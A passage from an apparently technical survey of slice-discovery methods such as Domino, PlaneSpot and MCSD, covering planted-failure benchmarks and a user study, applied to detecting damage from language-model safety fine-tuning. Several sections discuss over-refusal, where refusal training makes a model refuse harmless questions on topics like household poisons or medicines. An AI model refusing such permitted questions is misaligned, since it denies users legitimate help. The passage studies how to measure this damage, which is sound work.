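If an embedding carries no information about what defines the slice, the slice's questions will be spread evenly across the clusters, so *s* will be about 2% in each and the expected change will be about zero. For a cluster to lose 10 points, *s* has to be about 35%. A slice can therefore be found only if the embedding carries its defining feature, or something closely correlated with it, strongly enough to affect the clustering. The same applies to questions to a language model as to X-rays, whichever representation of the text or the model the search uses.

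Tests that plant a feature in the images often use a conspicuous one. Bissoto and colleagues added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines, and made each more common in patients with an enlarged heart. They trained a detector on these images and searched for its failures with a simplified version of Domino, which clusters images using the detector's predictions and embeddings from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. The search found groups of images on which the detector's accuracy matched its accuracy for each combination of marks, including failures that a comparison using only one mark would miss. However, a tag in the corner is far easier to see than most differences between patients.

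Their follow-up on real X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), is more informative about the choice of embedding. They ran the search twice on the same images and the same detector of enlarged hearts, first with CLIP and then with BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on biomedical images and text. Four of the 15 groups found with BiomedCLIP were linked to lung diseases, compared with none of the 15 found with CLIP. The BiomedCLIP search also found a group of older patients but missed a link with body weight that had appeared with CLIP. Random variation between runs may explain some of the difference, but anyone using only one embedding would have received a quite different list of patients to worry about depending on which one they chose.

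Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, compared embeddings on planted failures, where the right answer is known. They made small chest X-ray classifiers fail in three ways:

- by training on data where medical devices such as tubes were more common in patients without a collapsed lung;
- by including very few side views of enlarged hearts in the training data;
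- by giving 30% of the abnormal frontal views the wrong label.

Then they applied Domino to embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report, the metadata stored with the image, or a combination. The score is the share of the top ten images in the best slice that belonged to the planted group:

| Embedding | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
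| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No search, all errors | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata did extremely well on side views because it records the view. No embedding was best in all three cases, so a developer who doesn't know the failure can't know which to choose. Combining everything isn't a safe choice either, because it scored lower than the image alone when the labels were wrong.

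The metadata also records which images are frontal views, yet it did worst of all when those images had wrong labels. More than half of the runs with that embedding produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wrong labels also causing errors outside the planted group, so only a few of the many failures being clustered were relevant. Results improved for every embedding when the planted group grew from 20% to 30% of the test images. The embedding therefore needs to contain the right feature, but that alone does not ensure that the method will find the failure.

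These scores are somewhat generous because each search returned up to five slices, and the researchers reported whichever contained the most planted images. Someone looking for an unknown failure would have to guess which slice to trust. For wrong labels, clustering the images did no better than collecting all the errors.

### Naming the features in advance

One way to make sure an embedding contains a feature is to train a model to recognize it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with CAPRA, a system designed for hospitals that don't record details such as age, camera or image quality. CAPRA estimates these properties from each image, corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of images with real records, and forms groups from the results. On retinal photographs, most of the benefit came from having records for 2% to 5% of the images.

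The evidence comes from known subgroups. On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed 83.3% of the time with the property most closely tied to failure, compared with 37.6% for clusters of image features. On skin lesions, the figures were 81.7% and 29.1%. This large improvement is unsurprising because CAPRA had been trained to estimate those properties and the clustering had not. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did slightly worse than the image clusters, at 70.5% against 72.2%. ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, reached 84.2%.

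Groups can match a property fairly well and still give a misleading estimate of the damage. On the chest X-rays, the true performance gap between groups was 6.3 points, but the gap between CAPRA's groups was 22.5. On skin lesions, the true gap was a serious 33.4 points, but the gap between CAPRA's groups was 10.8, about a third of that.

Li and colleagues also tested CAPRA on retinal photographs from handheld cameras, which were not used to develop it. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across disease grades, was 69.1%, compared with 66.8% for a simpler version. The reported uncertainty was about 3 points for each. The test measured how well the system graded disease, but not whether it found the right subgroups in the handheld-camera photographs.

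CAPRA in effect fills in missing labels for preset groups, so it has the same limits as other methods that use preset groups. It would be useful to a developer who suspects, for example, that refusal training did more harm to answers for teenagers but has no record of users' ages.

### Gaps that the clustering creates

Li and colleagues treat a smaller gap between groups as a better result, while Bissoto and colleagues treat a larger one as better. Neither is right in general, because the aim is to find the gap that actually exists. A search can produce an artificially large gap by sorting images according to the model's mistakes.

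The 2026 study of enlarged hearts seems to have done this in part. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, but only from 80% to 94% across groups defined by records such as age, sex and other illnesses. However, the clustering used the detector's predictions, and in the group with 61% accuracy, the detector flagged 98% of the patients who had an enlarged heart and 98% of those who didn't. Its accuracy there was therefore roughly the share of patients who had an enlarged heart. Without that group, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, a spread of 16 points compared with 14 for the recorded groups.

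In a similar case from the earlier study, the search found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. At least 680 of the benign lesions must have been false alarms. Knowing that these false alarms are similar enough to form a cluster is useful, but low accuracy alone doesn't explain what they have in common.

Other groups hold up better. In the 2026 study, one group had a disproportionate number of men with a high body-mass index, and the detector caught only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, compared with 47% overall. The researchers formed the groups on one set of about 22,000 images and measured them on another, so the low rate isn't just due to the search selecting an unlucky cluster. Both sets came from the same collection, though, so the result may not apply to another hospital.

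Another weak group in the study contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the detector to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy on 200 pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is encouraging, but a three-point change on 200 images could easily be due to chance.

### Searching patient records instead of images

A search can avoid embeddings altogether if the data already come with descriptions. AFISP, from Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, works on hospital records. Its user supplies a list of characteristics, and the method proceeds in three steps:

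1. Estimate the model's expected error for each combination of characteristics.
2. Collect the patients with the highest expected error, such as the worst 10%.
3. Find short rules, such as "sepsis and anemia", that distinguish these patients from the rest, and test the model on everyone who fits each rule.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 characteristics. The model's overall AUC was 0.986, but AFISP found 13 subgroups with significantly worse performance. The lowest AUC was 0.81, for 562 patients with anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups were defined by two characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have identified them.

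The researchers did not test these subgroups on new patients. AFISP found and evaluated them on the same records, all from one hospital network. In simulated data with a planted failing subgroup, AFISP recovered that subgroup 83.4% of the time. An exhaustive search of all pairs of characteristics recovered it 94.6% of the time, but on the real records the search returned 748 overlapping subgroups, too many for a person to review carefully.

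Like any search of a fixed dataset, AFISP can find only what the records contain, but its second step can reveal a problem even when no short rule describes it. The AUC fell from 0.986 for all patients to 0.919 for the 5% with the highest expected error. After safety fine-tuning, a developer could similarly predict the change in score *d* from features of each question, then measure *d* on the 5% of fresh questions with the worst predicted change. A large drop would show that the damage is concentrated, even if no one yet knew where. If there were no drop, the damage might still be concentrated in a way that those features don't capture.

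## Planted errors: how often Domino, PlaneSpot and other methods find them

Checking the slices that a search reports doesn't show how many it missed. To count the misses, researchers plant failures. They train a model to do badly on a chosen group, hide the group's labels from the search, and see whether the search finds it. Liu and colleagues did this with three kinds of failure in chest X-rays. The studies that introduced Domino and PlaneSpot each did it with hundreds of models.

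### How Domino works

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to embed the inputs, cluster them in a way that accounts for the model's errors, and describe each cluster in words.

The embeddings are cross-modal, so pictures and text get comparable lists of numbers. An image network and a text network train together on pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, until matching pairs have similar embeddings. Captions mention what people notice, so similarity between embeddings should correspond fairly well to concepts a person would recognise. Domino uses CLIP for ordinary photographs. For chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity), the researchers trained embeddings on these data and doctors' reports. Domino usually compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers before clustering.

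The clustering uses a Gaussian mixture model with an addition. Each slice has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, but also its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. For an example with embedding *z*, true label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the model calculates

*L* = sum over slices *j* of P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ.

Here P(*j*) is the share of examples in slice *j*, and the other terms are the probabilities of that embedding, label and prediction within the slice. Domino looks for the slices that maximize the sum of log *L* over all examples. It alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each slice and adjusting each slice to fit its members.

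The weight γ controls how much Domino groups examples by similar errors rather than similar inputs. At zero, Domino ignores the errors and groups inputs that look alike. At a very high value, it groups examples with the same label and prediction even if they have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 because the many numbers in the embedding would otherwise outweigh the error. Suppose an image fits two slices equally well, except that its prediction has a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. The prediction favours the first slice by 1.8 to 1 when γ is 1, and by about 357 to 1 when γ is 10.

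Domino starts each slice with examples that mostly share one label and one prediction, such as false alarms, so the final slices tend to contain one type of error. It fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gap between predictions and labels:

gap = sum over classes of |share predicted to be in the class − share truly in it|.

This would adapt easily to a fine-tune. Whether the old model was right would replace the true label, and whether the new model is right would replace the prediction. The difference between the two models' accuracies is then the mean of *d*, the change in score. The ranking would have to keep the sign of that difference, since the absolute value treats an improvement like a loss.

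To name a slice, Domino takes the average embedding of its images and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of car photographs would probably be "car". For one image collection, the phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, and for medical data they came from doctors' reports.

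In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues applied Domino to a widely used image classifier that made 155 mistakes when detecting cars among 50,000 photographs. Domino's slices included car interiors, racing cars and police vehicles. Another slice had no evident theme.

### What Domino found among 1,235 planted failures

To plant one error, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of the people without neckties who wore glasses. Domino returned a slice whose top ten images all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

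The full benchmark has 1,235 trained models with three types of planted slice:

- in rare slices, a subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data;
- in correlated slices, the model can rely on a misleading cue, as with the eyeglasses;
- in mislabelled slices, 1% to 30% of a subgroup's training labels are wrong.

Of these models, 984 classify ordinary photographs, 221 classify chest X-rays and 30 detect seizures in EEGs. The main score is precision at 10, which Liu and colleagues' X-ray tests also use. It is the share of the top ten examples in the best-matching slice that belong to the planted group.

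Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Domino still missed almost two thirds of them, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this could give developers a "false sense of security".

On photographs, Domino's first choice of name was the planted group's exact name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlated slices and 39% of mislabelled ones. A random pick from the thousands of candidate phrases would almost never be right. Naming should be easier for a language model's test questions, because an ordinary text embedding can compare a question with a phrase.

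The best embedding depended on the type of failure. For trained photograph classifiers, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network trained only on images, but both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points of precision. Those features trailed by much less on correlated slices. A model that relies on eyeglasses has to represent eyeglasses, so its features can reveal the problem, as they did with chest drains. Likewise, the X-ray classifiers' own features did worst on rare and mislabelled slices but were competitive on correlated ones.

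Eyuboglu and colleagues also tested the embeddings on simulated predictions, making errors common inside the planted slice and random elsewhere. On X-rays, the best cross-modal embedding had an average precision of 0.765, compared with 0.695 for the best image-only one. On EEGs, the figures were 0.697 and 0.532, but they came from only 30 cases.

Methods generally scored higher on simulated predictions than on trained models. One reason is that a trained model may have other, unplanted weak groups, and a method gets no credit for finding one. The 36% may therefore understate how often Domino finds a real problem. However, counting only the best-matching slice is as generous here as in the X-ray tests.

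A much simpler method, which sorts examples by true label and prediction without any embedding, beat Domino's clustering on the correlated slices in photographs. This makes sense because if a model treats glasses as evidence of a necktie, most of its false alarms will be people with glasses. Correlated slices made up more than half of the cases (706 of 1,235). On rare and mislabelled slices, Domino's clustering reached a precision of 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. A developer looking for damage from a fine-tune should first read samples of the new refusals and the new wrong answers, since a strong pattern may be obvious without clustering.

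### PlaneSpot and the SpotCheck tests

PlaneSpot is simpler than Domino. Plumb and colleagues take the classifier's features for all images of one class and compress them to two dimensions, using a technique developed by biologists to identify cell types. They add the classifier's confidence, multiplied by a small weight, as a third dimension and cluster the results with a Gaussian mixture model. They use a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters.

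Extreme compression helps PlaneSpot find planted slices. In a test on 50 sets of artificial images, it found 85% of them with two dimensions, 86% with four and 53% with sixteen. Including the confidence score also helps. On the 20 sets used for tuning, PlaneSpot found 57% of planted slices without the score and 95% when the score had a weight of only 0.025.

Plumb and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight searches the embedding for a compact region with high loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The region must have a minimum size so that it doesn't contain only a few bad examples. Barlow trains a decision tree, which splits the images by one feature at a time, to predict where errors occur. The features come from a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images.

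SpotCheck, built for the comparison, generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The classifier detects whether a picture contains a square. Six to eight properties vary, such as an object's colour or the background's texture. Each planted slice is a combination of five to seven properties, such as "orange striped squares with text on a speckled background".

Plumb and colleagues planted failures by giving every training image in a slice the wrong label, while the test images had correct labels. Each classifier was almost always wrong on its one to three planted slices and right on about 99% of everything else. The researchers therefore knew every failing slice, which is impossible with real photographs.

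They then scored each method in three steps:

1. A reported group belongs to a true slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice.
2. A method has found a true slice if all the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images.
3. The discovery rate is the number of true slices found divided by the number of true slices, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that belong to no true slice.

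Suppose a true slice has 100 images. A method reports one group of 60 images, 54 of them from the slice, and another group of 40, with 36 from the slice. Both groups are 90% pure and together contain 90 of the slice's 100 images, so the method counts as having found the slice. This scoring lets a person combine "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" into "zebras". It is also stricter than precision at 10, which a method can satisfy by finding ten images out of thousands.

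Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because real photographs are harder, the researchers lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. In a smaller test, they used types of bird from another collection, OpenImages, and lowered the second threshold further, to 30%.

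| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The drop on COCO is worse than it looks, because the criteria were looser there. Even the best method missed half of the planted slices, although researchers had deliberately made the model fail on them.

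The rankings also depend on the images. Domino did worse than Spotlight on artificial shapes but much better on COCO. Part of the reason is CLIP, which may not represent striped squares as well as photographs. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's, its discovery rate on artificial images rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Eyuboglu and colleagues found the opposite on photographs, where the classifier's own features did worst.

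### Why the searches miss slices

Every method's discovery rate on artificial images fell as the number of planted slices rose from one to three, and false discoveries became more common. Discovery rates also fell with more planted slices on COCO when the researchers kept the slices equally broad. Earlier tests had mostly planted one failure per model, so their results probably overstated how well the methods work.

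A fine-tune might damage many more than three slices. The unlearned models that Ko and colleagues tested failed on subjects as varied as cooking and mythology. If a fine-tune damages several narrow groups of questions in each of many subjects, there could be dozens of slices to find. Neither Domino's benchmark nor SpotCheck shows how well any method would work with that many.

Missing some failures could also make a repair backfire. Plumb and colleagues point to experiments in which fixing one failure often made the model worse on others. A developer who retrains a model to answer medical questions again might not notice that its chemistry answers have become worse.

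**Narrow slices.** In SpotCheck, each property added to a slice's definition roughly halves the number of matching images. All the methods except Spotlight found fewer slices as the definitions became more specific. On COCO, all four methods had more trouble with groups like "elephants with people" than with groups like "zebras".

Cluster size explains part of the problem. If Domino divides a 10,000-question test into 25 clusters, each cluster contains 400 questions on average. Suppose a fine-tune lowers accuracy by 30 points on a group of 50 questions and raises it by 0.6 points elsewhere. Even if all 50 questions land in the same average-sized cluster, they make up only an eighth of it. The expected loss in that cluster is about 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

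With 200 clusters of 50 questions, the damaged group could fill one cluster and show its full 30-point loss. But small clusters are noisy. If the change scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, four or five of the 200 clusters would show a loss of 14 points or more by chance. Searching for narrower damage therefore requires more test questions as well as more clusters.

**Merging.** A method can merge two failing slices into one cluster. If half the cluster comes from each slice, it is only 50% pure for either one, so under SpotCheck's rules it belongs to neither. When PlaneSpot failed to find a slice, on average 57% of the slice's images were in clusters that had merged several true slices. The average was 33% to 39% for the other three methods.

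Plumb and colleagues looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for ten of the worst cases. In eight of them, the slices were easy to tell apart by eye but the clustering had merged them anyway, so mixing of the slices in the features was not the main cause. These methods use the errors to form groups, and the errors in both slices were the same, which probably contributed.

Refusal training could easily cause this problem. If a model starts refusing questions about both household poisons and self-defence law, the failures look the same, and a high γ would group the two topics together. A developer might conclude that the model now refuses anything that sounds dangerous, when it has become worse on only two specific subjects. Clustering the inputs again within each bad slice, this time ignoring the errors, is a quick way to check.

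Most of the remaining failures came from impure clusters, which contained too many images from outside any failing slice. This was Barlow's main problem. Spotlight doesn't assign every image to a group, and on average it left out 13% of the images in the slices it missed.

The results depend heavily on settings that a developer can't check without already knowing which slices have errors. On the tuning sets, Spotlight found 88% of slices when the minimum slice size was 1% or 2% of the data, but 49% when it was 0.5% and 48% when it was 4%. Domino found 72% with γ at 10 and 48% with γ at 5.

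Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they had planted the failures. They also found that two settings with nearly the same average could detect different slices. Spotlight did almost equally well overall with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the results diverged on slices with more or fewer defining properties. If a fine-tune damages both broad and narrow groups, a single setting may not find them all, so it would be sensible to run the search at several sizes.

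### Newer methods

Domino and PlaneSpot rely on clustering to produce coherent slices. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, instead measure coherence directly. Their method, MCSD, links each example to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. It then chooses a slice of fixed size that makes

total loss in the slice + λ × number of links between its members

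as large as possible. The weight λ sets the importance of coherence relative to error. In practice, the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, solves the resulting optimisation problem, and keeps the examples with the highest weights.

Counting links between neighbours can be a better measure of a slice's coherence than how widely the slice spreads, because similar inputs can form a long, curved band in the embedding, where neighbours are close but the two ends are far apart. In one face dataset, blond men had more varied embeddings than blond people in general, even though they are a narrower group. The link count ranked narrower groups as more coherent in every comparison Yu and colleagues made.

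They tested MCSD on 886 publicly available cases from Domino's benchmark, all of them photographs. The precision at 10 was:

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD beat Domino by about 9 to 11 points on every type. PlaneSpot, which had won all three of Plumb and colleagues' tests, came last. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot's designers used the classifier's own features. The scoring also differed, since precision at 10 doesn't reward a method for finding most of a slice. The evidence doesn't support calling any of these methods the best overall.

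Yu and colleagues also tested MCSD on text, using a classifier of toxic online comments in which they had not planted a failure. On comments that the search had not used, the classifier caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in MCSD's slice, compared with 56.1% in Domino's. Most comments in MCSD's slice expressed positive attitudes towards minority groups, which the classifier apparently associated with non-toxic comments. ChatGPT suggested this description after comparing ten comments from the slice with ten others, and the researchers agreed after reading the comments.

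On chest X-rays, adding training images of the kinds MCSD had identified raised accuracy on the worst labelled group from 40.3% to 70.1%. Adding the same number of random images raised it only to 50.0%.

MCSD is convenient for finding damage from a fine-tune because it needs only one number for each example, so a developer could replace the loss with the fall in score, −*d*. The developer still has to choose the slice size. Yu and colleagues used 5% of the data for small sets and 1% for those with at least 5,000 examples. On a 10,000-question test, 1% would be 100 questions, only half of a damaged slice of 200. The method finds more slices by removing the first one and searching again, so a size that is too large could take in part of a neighbouring slice before the search reaches it.

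*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" for a bird, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the examples the model got wrong and identifies which concepts would most change the predictions if altered. It clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, then names each cluster with the concepts that most affect membership in it.

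On four image collections with known failures, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of 0.83 to 1.00 when the two parts of the model were trained together. Domino's was 0.41 to 0.86 on the same models. The difference was larger for whole slices. On average, 66% to 95% of the examples in CB-SLICE's matched slices belonged to the known group, compared with 2% to 53% for Domino.

These results partly reflect an easier task, because the labelled concepts included the cause of the model's errors. In a test where birds' backgrounds misled the model, the background was one of the concepts. In a test with coloured digits, the researchers added "red" to the list. CB-SLICE would have had more trouble with a cause that nobody had labelled. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels. They didn't compare it with MCSD or PlaneSpot.

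The named concepts can still reveal more than the planted failure. In the bird test, the model correctly classified roughly 80% of land birds photographed over water, so the background couldn't fully explain its mistakes. One CB-SLICE cluster showed that the model was also getting the birds' size wrong. But CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so it can't measure how often the model fails on such birds.

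CB-SLICE also offers some help in choosing the number of slices. On the digits, the quantity it minimises stopped improving at about five to ten slices, and its scores against the known answer levelled off in the same range. A developer could track that quantity without knowing the answer. But this evidence comes from one small artificial dataset, and most language models don't make their predictions through a list of named concepts.

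*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for tasks such as locating objects in images, scores how well each example matches a proposed description instead of drawing firm boundaries between slices. It then looks for descriptions where errors become more common as the match improves. This approach could suit damage that fades with distance from a topic, as the damage from unlearning seems to do.

### Finding groups in a language model's features

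Nearly all of these tests used images. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied groups of online comments using the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't plant failures. Their method also repeatedly selected a comment, usually one of those it was least certain about, and was told whether it belonged to the group.

A few hundred answers were enough to identify comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. A simple classifier's accuracy on groups defined by reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", improved little with fewer than 1,000 answers. A small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy on the "disagree" group with only 250 answers, but it needed careful tuning. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the group's size, because if a fifth of comments belonged to it, always answering "no" would be 80% accurate.

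Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shared words. If they are right, a search should find damage more easily in answers to questions about drug interactions than in answers to questions that share only a worried tone. The second kind would presumably be even harder to find with a method that uses no labels.

### How planted failures differ from real ones

A model trained on wrong labels for every orange striped square fails on almost all of them. Fine-tuning may do much milder damage, such as the fall from 80% to 50% in the worked example. Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every image in a slice because gentler methods often didn't work. In 50 test cases, mislabelling half of the images in each slice produced all the intended failures in 36, and mislabelling 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the classifier still classified those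 images well.

Some attempts to plant failures using photographs also didn't work. Plumb and colleagues discarded 25 of their 90 main COCO cases for this reason. Yu and colleagues found that in the public version of Domino's benchmark, models did better than average on a number of the supposedly failing slices, which a method would be right to ignore. They therefore used only the worst slice in each case.

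Natural failures can also be smaller and narrower than people expect. Earlier research had suggested that an image classifier recognised tench, a kind of fish, partly by the hands holding them. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new photographs each of tench held by people, tench in nets and tench underwater. The classifier recognised all 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. It seemed to be weaker on underwater photographs, not on all photographs without hands, and the gap was about 12 percentage points instead of nearly 100. Even that gap is uncertain because it is based on only five misses.

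Planted failures may resemble over-refusal more than any other kind of damage. Refusal training can teach a model to give the same wrong response to a whole group of similar harmless questions, much as wrong labels do. The discovery rates in these tests are probably much higher than they would be for answers that become slightly vaguer, which is a very different kind of failure.

The false discovery rates are even harder to apply. Plumb and colleagues could calculate them only on artificial images, because on COCO a reported group that matches no planted slice might still be a real failure. They also left out every case in which a method found nothing, which may make weaker methods such as Barlow look better. Most importantly, the artificial classifiers made almost no mistakes outside the planted slices, so there were few unrelated errors that a method could mistake for a pattern. Fine-tuning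 changes many of a language model's answers for no systematic reason, so a false discovery rate of 2% on coloured squares is little help in predicting the rate for a language model.

Developers could measure both rates on their own test questions. They would first run the same language model twice, with some randomness in its answers, to get change scores that contain no damage from training. They could then change right answers to wrong ones on several labelled topics, matching the size and number of losses they expect from the fine-tune, and run the search. They would know every damaged slice, as in SpotCheck, but with real questions and realistic noise. They could also use this test to choose γ or a slice size before searching the results of the actual fine-tune.

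## The user study: whether people draw correct conclusions from slices

Once a search has returned a group of bad answers, someone has to work out what they have in common. A developer who knows that they all involve drug interactions, for example, can collect more training data on that topic. Researchers mostly skip this step in tests with planted failures, because they already know what the group is. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe slices in words, then checked whether the model did badly on the groups that fit those descriptions.

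### How the study worked

Johnson and colleagues trained a small image network to detect objects in COCO photographs. They planted no failures, so any weaknesses were natural. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot, and four sets of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, for 60 slices in total. Every photograph contained the object, so an error always meant the model had missed it.

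The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at 20 photographs with the model's mistakes outlined in red, wrote one description of a group where the model seemed to do badly, and marked the photographs that matched the description. They didn't know which method had produced the slice.

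This gave 180 descriptions to check. For each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by similarity to the description, then went down the list and kept up to 40 that really fitted. A description counted as correct if

accuracy on typical photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that fit the description > 20 points.

The "typical" photographs were the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". The researchers didn't use the whole class because CLIP seems to favour clear, unobstructed views. The model found the broccoli in 88% of those photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, so comparing a CLIP-selected sample with the whole class could hide a weakness.

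### How often people were right

The researchers found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. They also repeated the check in two other ways, once with the whole class as the comparison, and once with the whole class and a search that looked for photographs closer to the description than to the object's name alone:

| Source of the slice | Main check | Whole class as comparison | Whole class and different search |
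|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three sources rank in the same order in every column, but the overall share of correct descriptions ranges from 37% to 68%, so a single figure such as 51% does not represent how often people describe slices correctly.

In the main check, only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Its advantage was significant at every threshold tested from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30. The difference between Domino and PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.06). But PlaneSpot had found more of the planted slices in COCO than Domino had, so a method that does well on planted failures isn't necessarily the one that helps people most.

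People who looked at a random handful of mistakes still wrote a correct description about a third of the time, so Domino's contribution is the 38 percentage points above that baseline.

Even this comparison may make Domino look better than it is. Domino groups photographs by their CLIP embeddings, and all three checks also used CLIP to find matching photographs. The significance tests treated the descriptions as independent, although three people described each slice and each person wrote twelve descriptions. The photographs used for checking came from the same test set as the slices, so they could include some of the failures the description was based on.

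### Coherent slices were no more reliable

Participants found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 photographs as fitting their description, compared with 8.8 for random errors. Earlier researchers often treated this kind of coherence as evidence that a slice was useful.

The number of matching photographs was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The study was small, so it could have missed a weak association, but probably not a strong one.

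People also disagreed about what they were looking at. All three viewers gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Even this count of agreement is generous, because the researchers accepted two descriptions as a match if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as matches.

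This disagreement gives developers a reason to show each slice to several people and test all of their descriptions. The additional descriptions take little extra work, and one of them may be right when the first is wrong.

### Why a perfect description can be wrong

The zebra example from Plumb and colleagues shows how this happens. If a search returns only the 10% of photographs of zebras with people that the model gets wrong, the best description of them is "zebras with people", but the model is right on the other 90% of photographs that fit that description.

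Most methods return some correct answers too, which makes the problem milder but harder to notice. Let *e* be the true error rate for the group, and suppose a failure is *k* times as likely as a correct answer to end up in the slice. The error rate inside the slice is then

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

If *e* is 10% and *k* is 9, half of the slice is errors. A viewer would conclude that the model fails on zebras with people five times as often as it actually does.

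Domino uses the model's mistakes when it forms groups, and PlaneSpot uses the model's confidence, so both tend to raise *k* above 1. This helps them find planted failures, but it also makes the slices less representative. Johnson and colleagues think this is why coherence didn't predict correctness, though they didn't measure it directly.

The same thing happens with text and without any clustering. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a model that answers questions from a paragraph of Wikipedia. Four of the ten experts in the user study suspected that the model was easily distracted by other names or numbers of the same kind as the answer, such as a second person's name when the question asked who did something. The model had made 192 mistakes that fitted this idea. But it was right on 79% of all questions where the paragraph contained such a distractor, compared with 80%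 of all questions whose answer was a name, number or similar item. These experts rejected or revised their belief once they built groups that also included the questions the model got right.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrongly chosen name or number with a meaningless symbol, however, the model got 48% of the 192 questions right. Distraction did cause many of those mistakes, even though questions with distractors were not a weak group, so finding the cause of some errors is different from finding a slice.

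### The same mistake after a fine-tune

Suppose a test includes 400 harmless questions about medicines. A model gets 320 of them right before safety training and 316 after it, because 24 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. The mean of *d*, the change in score, is −0.01, which is hardly any damage.

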